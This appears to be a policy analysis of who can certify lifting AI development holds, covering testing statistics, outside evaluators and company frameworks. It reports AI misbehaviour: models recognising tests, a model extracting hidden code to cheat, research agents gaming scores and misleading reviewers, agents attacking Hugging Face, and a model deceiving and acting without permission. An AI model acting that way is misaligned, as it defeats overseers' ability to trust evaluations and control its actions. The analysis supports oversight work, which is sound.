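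Failure-free trials are a feasible way to show a low failure rate when each trial is an automated test that takes a few seconds. But showing that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' sample objective of 1 in 10 million per year would take 30 million years of operation without a failure. Running 30 million copies for one year wouldn't be equivalent, because copies of one model don't give independent trials.

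Trials can also be less independent than they look. If testers write 300 questions and reword each one 100 times, their 30,000 trials may be equivalent to only 300 independent ones, which would raise the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, but a criminal or a misaligned model would search for situations the testers left out.

Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a system that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Whether this is tolerable depends on what a failure does, which no number of trials can show.

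Most safety tests give a pass or a fail, not an estimate of the failure rate. Their value depends on how often unsafe systems pass. In the table below, 90% of safe systems pass each test and the tests are independent.

| Unsafe systems that pass one test | Effect of one pass on the odds of safety | Passes needed to reach 25 | Safe systems that would pass them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 9 | 2 | 81% |
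| 30% | × 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 50% | × 1.8 | 6 | 53% |
| 70% | × 1.3 | 13 | 25% |

Weak tests can be combined into strong evidence, but a certifier that required six passes on the 50% test would reject almost half of all safe systems. The certifier could allow some failures, but each one would divide the odds that the system is safe by five, and the developer would need about three more passes to make up for it.

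The table also assumes that an unsafe system has a fresh chance of failing each test. But AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. If 5% of unsafe systems recognised every test and passed for that reason, no number of passes could raise the ratio above 20, so the developer in the example could never reach 25. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers both track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which work can't go ahead.

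Nobody knows the real percentages for today's tests. To measure how many unsafe systems pass, testers would need unsafe systems to test. Researchers can make some by deliberately training models to misbehave, and Anthropic's sketch proposes checking its monitoring on three of them. Even if the monitoring caught all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. To show that it misses no more than 4%, it would have to catch all of about 75 such models. The deliberately trained models would also have to resemble those that go wrong by accident.

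*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method for calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results in practice. A certifier should probably use such calculations mainly to reject weak evidence. A developer's evidence is too weak if it falls short even on generous assumptions, but if it passes, the certifier still needs to check those assumptions.

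### Measuring capability

A capability hold also requires assessing how capable a system is, to determine whether the hold covers it. This should be easier than assessing whether the system is safe, but the result can still be badly wrong.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

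METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, partly because of the cheating and partly because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

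Suppose a hold applied to every model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first scoring rule and covered under the other two. Each rule is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown a skill at finding security holes that is more worrying than the ability to do the task. Whoever chose the scoring rule would therefore decide whether the hold applied, and should have to choose the rule before seeing the results.

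METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible, but it means the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures.

METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could mean either that alignment had improved or that monitoring had stopped working. METR argues that evaluators can't tell which from a normal pre-release test, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

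### Evidence from AI researchers

AI systems increasingly produce safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment problems to fix, such as deception and flattering the user. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models for about 30 minutes each, and kept improving their scores on public tests.

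The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. But each human had at most eight hours and no chance to revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

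In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A developer under a hold would want to use a permitted system in this way to make a more capable one safe. But the agent was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on an audit the agent hadn't used.

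Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a much less favourable result. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a small sample. But when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

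These results are compatible because Chen's agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. A safety case needs both kinds of work. Agents may soon be good at reducing a danger that people can already measure, but someone still has to decide whether the measurement accurately reflects the danger.

In one of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe, agents ran experiments too small to detect much, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive finding. This would be especially harmful in a safety case, because the central claim of many safety cases is that a search for danger found nothing. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach, so the research stayed weak.

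*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Researchers can't measure an advanced system's alignment directly, so they have to use substitutes. Errors in the agents' work are also likely to be harder to spot than errors in human work.

### Who can check it?

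Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, so AI monitors did most of the checking. They flagged 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating, none of which the paper reports as a success. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the test or tried to mislead the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating, and the agents ran on the same model. It may have missed whatever the agents would overlook, so 2.4% is a minimum.

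A certifier could rerun a random sample of the methods. With 39 bad methods among 1,601, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about half the time, while a sample of 120 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Rerunning 120 would take only around 60 hours on a single processor. Rerunning would expose the lucky scores, but a method that imitated the test would get the same high score again, so the certifier would also need someone to read the code. The certifier couldn't rerun a frontier training run, because it would cost far too much and the hold might forbid it.

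Some checks don't require reproducing the work. Chen's agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and the system locked the description so they couldn't change it afterwards. A certifier could require the same of developers. It could also plant known errors in the evidence and count how many its reviewers find. If they found 15 out of 20, it should expect them to miss about a quarter of similar real errors. Checking the evidence with another company's model would also help, though models trained on much the same text may miss the same errors.

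People can also review the reasoning without repeating the experiments. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Such reviews are slow and require reviewers who know the subject well enough. Kirgis and colleagues could rely on their graders because the graders had spent months on the same questions. Many people who know a frontier model that well work for the company that wants to build the next one.

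## Can AI developers certify the end of their own holds?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused parts of their AI work and decided themselves when to resume. Most of these holds came after a model did something during training or testing that the company hadn't authorised. The table runs to the start of December 2026, and most of its contents come from the companies' own statements.

| What the company stopped | Stated condition for resuming | Who lifted the hold, and when | When the public learned of it | Outside check |
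|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet tools in its research clusters | Each task meets tighter security standards | OpenAI, task by task; many were still on hold in August | August | None reported |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI, after two weeks | 18 August | None reported |
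| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Validated safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | OpenAI, 28 August | 18 August | None reported |
| Anthropic: some training environments and outside security tests | Real-time monitoring and stronger test environments | Anthropic, after several weeks; most work had resumed by 1 September | 31 August | None reported |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, after an incident on 20 September | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI, which resumed training on 1 October | Pause: by 25 September. Restart: 23 October | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier, but hadn't verified its fixes |
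| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None; OpenAI dropped the release | Not lifted | 28 September | None reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Still in force | 30 November | None reported |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Safety and security keep up with development | Still in force | 30 November | None reported |

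OpenAI's August holds followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk policy. The tighter security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company disclosed that run's hold. OpenAI had not named a score or test that would count as "more evidence of alignment", so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had obtained that evidence.

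The September pause ended in much the same way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of AI agents attack its restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training eleven days after the incident but didn't announce this for another three weeks, so anyone who thought the repairs inadequate had no chance to object before the restart.

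GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI never set a condition for releasing it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to shelve it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it. It could therefore release a closely related model without lifting the hold, which covers a product and not a level of capability.

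Anthropic disclosed its summer hold when it was mostly over. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria. These criteria are the closest any of the holds came to a nuclear inspector's checklist, but they applied to teams of engineers, not to models.

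On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the delay will last at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that no incident prompted it and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Smaller-scale capability research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

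OpenAI and Anthropic chose opposite defaults. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so its pause would have continued until the company decided to end it. Anthropic's delay ends in January, and training begins, unless the company finds its progress inadequate and extends the delay, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic employees who have doubts in January will therefore have to argue for an extension. At OpenAI in September, employees' doubts could prolong the pause without such an argument, provided the company listened.

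The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June doesn't belong in the table because Anthropic didn't impose it. According to a timeline in The Next Web, the company withheld its most powerful model, then released it, and the White House later shut it down. A government hold like this provides little evidence of how well a company judges itself.

### Who signs off at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In 2024 OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. If a model reaches the Critical level, the policy also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not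 plan to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company decides to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also records why it accepts that risk and what could make its reasoning fail. It has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra in August. Inside the company, then, the burden of proof is at least partly on those who think a model is below the threshold.

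But under OpenAI's framework, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves a lot of discretion to whoever makes it. OpenAI may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The Safety Advisory Group and senior executives can also propose changes to the framework. The company presents important changes to the board committee and publishes them within 30 days of the update. So the people who apply the standard can also propose changes to it, and the public may find out only after the new version is in use.

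On 29 September OpenAI proposed a stricter process for reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that a developer would have to write a safety case before each frontier training run. Several senior managers would review it, including the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the run.

How much the extra reviewers add depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would approve 90% of safe runs and 30% of unsafe ones. If their judgements are independent, all three will approve about 73% of safe runs but only 2.7% of unsafe ones. Approval is then 27 times as likely for a safe run, slightly above the 25 that the developer in the burden-of-proof example needed. If the three always agree, the ratio is only 3, and the second and third vetoes add nothing. Executives who read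 the same document, own shares in the same company and work towards the same launch date will probably be closer to always agreeing.

One of the vetoes would belong to a manager who wants the run to happen. OpenAI would make the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to be careful, but it may also give them a reason to classify an incident as less serious than it was. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management.

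The Indian Express notes that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. It would give nobody a veto over pretraining, the stage Anthropic has delayed.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2, from October 2024, gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on a model's safeguards and required them to report it to the board. The company had also promised to stop work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures.

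Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that promise, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports, which disclose dangers to outsiders but don't oblige the company to stop.

The headline of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* proved premature, since Anthropic paused some training that summer and delayed more in November. But these holds are now largely at the company's discretion. It is also odd to make a hold depend on a lead over competitors. If a rival catches up, the reason to stay paused disappears, even though nobody has learned more about whether the model is safe.

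Mowshowitz suggested a hold of this kind in September. He thought Anthropic had a clear lead in the strongest models and could wait until the end of the year to release more, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or another developer caught up. Citing legal concerns, he advised Anthropic not to announce the hold. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so a company that wants to slow down may have reason to keep the terms private, which prevents the public from holding it to them.

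### Why a developer might judge well

Developers often see a problem first. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and dropped the release without a regulator having to prove anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, learned of the falsified leak tests at Three Mile Island from a former operator.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI paused and resumed its reinforcement learning within two weeks, while the hearings on Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor took years. A hold that is easy to end is also easier to start, because executives would hesitate to stop a run over an ambiguous warning if every pause meant years of hearings.

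Some checks depend on information that companies want to keep secret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assessing important new algorithms before using them in training, both for safety and for how easily staff can monitor the resulting models. An outsider who doesn't know that an algorithm exists can't ask for such an assessment. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how many problems remain.

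Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practice can spread by example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A careful, well-documented hold could spread the same way.

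In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to raise standards, which encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the industry's best standards are still far too low.

### Why it might not

The simplest objection is that a developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it has a financial incentive to restart while the risk to society is still too high. Suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $5 billion, and a disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $500 billion. By the lifting rule, the company does best to restart once the risk is below about 1%. If the delay costs society as a whole $10 billion and the disaster would cost it $50 trillion, society should wait until the risk is below 0.02%, about one-fiftieth of the company's threshold.

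The figures are invented, but the gap doesn't require dishonesty. Two boards could agree on every test result and still reach different decisions if one represented shareholders and the other everyone. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November, when it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. However, investors don't always punish caution. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though a one-day price move can have many causes.

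Competition makes waiting less attractive even to a company that cares about everybody. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rival with an equally dangerous system is six weeks behind, a six-week delay only postpones the danger, unless the developer uses the time to find safeguards that the rival will also adopt.

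Another problem is that the companies wrote the conditions in the table and then judged whether they had met them. Amodei's condition is that Anthropic be satisfied. He may well be hard to satisfy, but he hasn't specified what would count as enough progress, so nobody can show in January that he judged it wrongly. He could easily fix this by publishing, before the decision, a list of the results that would lead Anthropic to extend the delay.

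Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan's criticism of OpenAI's safety proposals. In Heelan's reading, OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. This is a dispute about the burden of proof. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

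### What the companies say

Neither company claims that it should be the only judge. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants legislation. After its summer hold, Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's claim that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI's leaders call for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company also says it would rather never build superintelligence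 than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future.

Amodei makes a similar promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise also puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is danger, since Anthropic continues until something changes its chief executive's mind. That is weaker than the rule OpenAI applied to Astra, under which doubt alone was enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

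Some outsiders don't want to rely on either promise. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He cited OpenAI's own warnings about its technology as support. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the entire industry, not just one company.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If its members all stopped and restarted under the same conditions, none would lose ground to another by waiting. But they would still share an interest in restarting, and developers outside the group could carry on.

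### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once imposed a hold on themselves and then largely lifted it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease, or bacteria that spread cancer genes. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter in the journal *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied with the request.

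About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume. Precautions had to match the risk, and included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. Scientists had decided that the hold could end, but a government agency, the US National Institutes of Health, wrote the lasting rules, a set of detailed guidelines issued in 1976. The agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the guidelines, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

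Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although they were making public policy. Others pointed out that the organisers had kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities and asked a panel of residents with no stake in the work to examine them. After months of hearings, the panel upheld the biologists' judgement and let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. The review took only about half a year.

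Other critics thought the moratorium had been needless. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter but came to regret it. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines within a few years, and nobody has traced a public health disaster to the experiments.

Asilomar, which defenders of self-regulation often cite, was in many ways a success. But the danger seems to have been small, so resuming the work was the right decision whoever made it. Asilomar therefore didn't test whether the biologists would have kept the moratorium going for ten years if the danger had been real.

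They also had less to lose than AI developers. Stanford did apply for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and both inventors had signed Berg's letter. But the biotechnology industry barely existed, and no company's survival depended on the next experiment. The moratorium also applied to every laboratory at once, so nobody lost a discovery to a rival by waiting. OpenAI acted alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which in Mowshowitz's view left Anthropic in a strong position.

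## Could outside evaluators or national safety institutes certify it?

An outside body can certify the end of a capability hold only if it can see and understand the developer's evidence, is independent enough to displease the developer, and has the legal power to keep the hold in place. No existing organisation meets all these conditions. The table describes four candidates as of early December 2026.

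| Candidate | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Can it stop or release a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; one training run at OpenAI | High, but few staff | Takes no payment from developers, but needs their permission | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to share | High | Publicly funded, in a ministry that also promotes the AI industry | No |
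| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Whatever developers agree to share | In doubt | Publicly funded, in a department that also promotes American business | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided |

### What METR can see

METR has tested frontier models since GPT-4 in 2023. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of these evaluations as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could already download. A hold mostly concerns models that nobody outside the company can download, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's permission to test them.

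Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone knowing. METR could publish this finding but could not make the companies act on it.

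METR also has few people for the amount of material. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's safeguards but had not verified its fixes.

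### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a London-based group that studies deceptive AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things a model test doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. This kind of access is close to essential for a capability hold, which has to cover training.

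In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The two companies have carried out these commitments very differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from their reports. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

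NDTV also reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead lists these as examples of what Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture (how it is built) can't check Anthropic's own assessment of how easy a new design is to monitor.

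METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. There are four:

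- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and checking whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing what it will cover.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks.
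- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs.

These are useful projects, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI responds that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects to give assessors more access over time.

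The rules on talking to staff are the most worrying part for anyone who wants these assessors to certify something. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week during training, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent records to publish this, whereas the former operator at Three Mile Island could talk about the leak tests without any company's approval.

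In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

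Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom American bank regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even if METR published a damning report in January, Anthropic could still begin pretraining its next model, because the only condition it has set is that it be satisfied itself.

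### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its reviews, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they examine. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment closely resembles contract work.

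A capability hold would make such ties more harmful than they are now. An evaluator that finds fault with a model today causes the developer some embarrassment, but one that refuses to certify that a hold can end could cost the developer billions. If the developer can choose another evaluator, it will look for a more lenient one.

AI Futures Project suggests that governments could certify independent evaluators the way they approve ship classifiers, which are private societies that inspect ships and issue certificates governments rely on. But shipowners pay the societies and can switch between them, which gives each society a reason not to be the strictest. In December 1999 the oil tanker Erika broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA. French courts later held RINA partly responsible, so a private certifier can be made to pay for a bad certificate, though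 the threat of liability would mean little after an AI catastrophe. It would be safer to have developers pay into a common fund and let a public body choose which evaluator examines each developer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its safeguards, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this.

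AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the 308-word accord uses "should" throughout. The accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties, though it acknowledges that the measures might later make sense as law. AI Central sees this as an attempt by the biggest companies to write rules that they already meet and smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

Under an accord this loose, a company can appear to keep its promises with a weak assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, since the accord doesn't require employee-like access. But Altman had promised such access two and a half weeks before the signing, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it.

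The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, does have the power to compel answers. It is investigating several AI companies and plans to demand testimony from METR as well. This might bring out facts that the companies would rather keep private, but it might also make them more careful about what they show METR, because anything an evaluator learns could end up in a government case.

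### National institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. The United States created a similar institute within the Commerce Department, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both depend on developers to share their models voluntarily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with both (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for release.

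Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or keep one off the market. The British government said at the start that its institute, the best-equipped public tester in Europe, was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe, which is what a certifier does.

The institutes can work with intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, which METR can't easily do. This lets them judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear or biological weapon is dangerous without asking the developer to guess at secrets. They don't depend on developers for money either. But both institutes sit in departments that also promote business, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima.

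It is harder to tell whether CAISI could do the technical work. People involved in planning the industry's own standards body say the centre may lack the skills and money to test the most advanced models, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which relays a report from The Information. They have an interest in saying so, because the main argument for a private tester is that the public one is weak. If they are right, Congress could fix the budget more easily than the shortage of qualified people willing to work for a government salary.

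The American government has stopped a model anyway, but the power to do so came from the White House. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking forced officials into "improvised regulation" twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Improvising lets officials act quickly, but developers can't know in advance what evidence officials will accept.

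### The companies' own standards body

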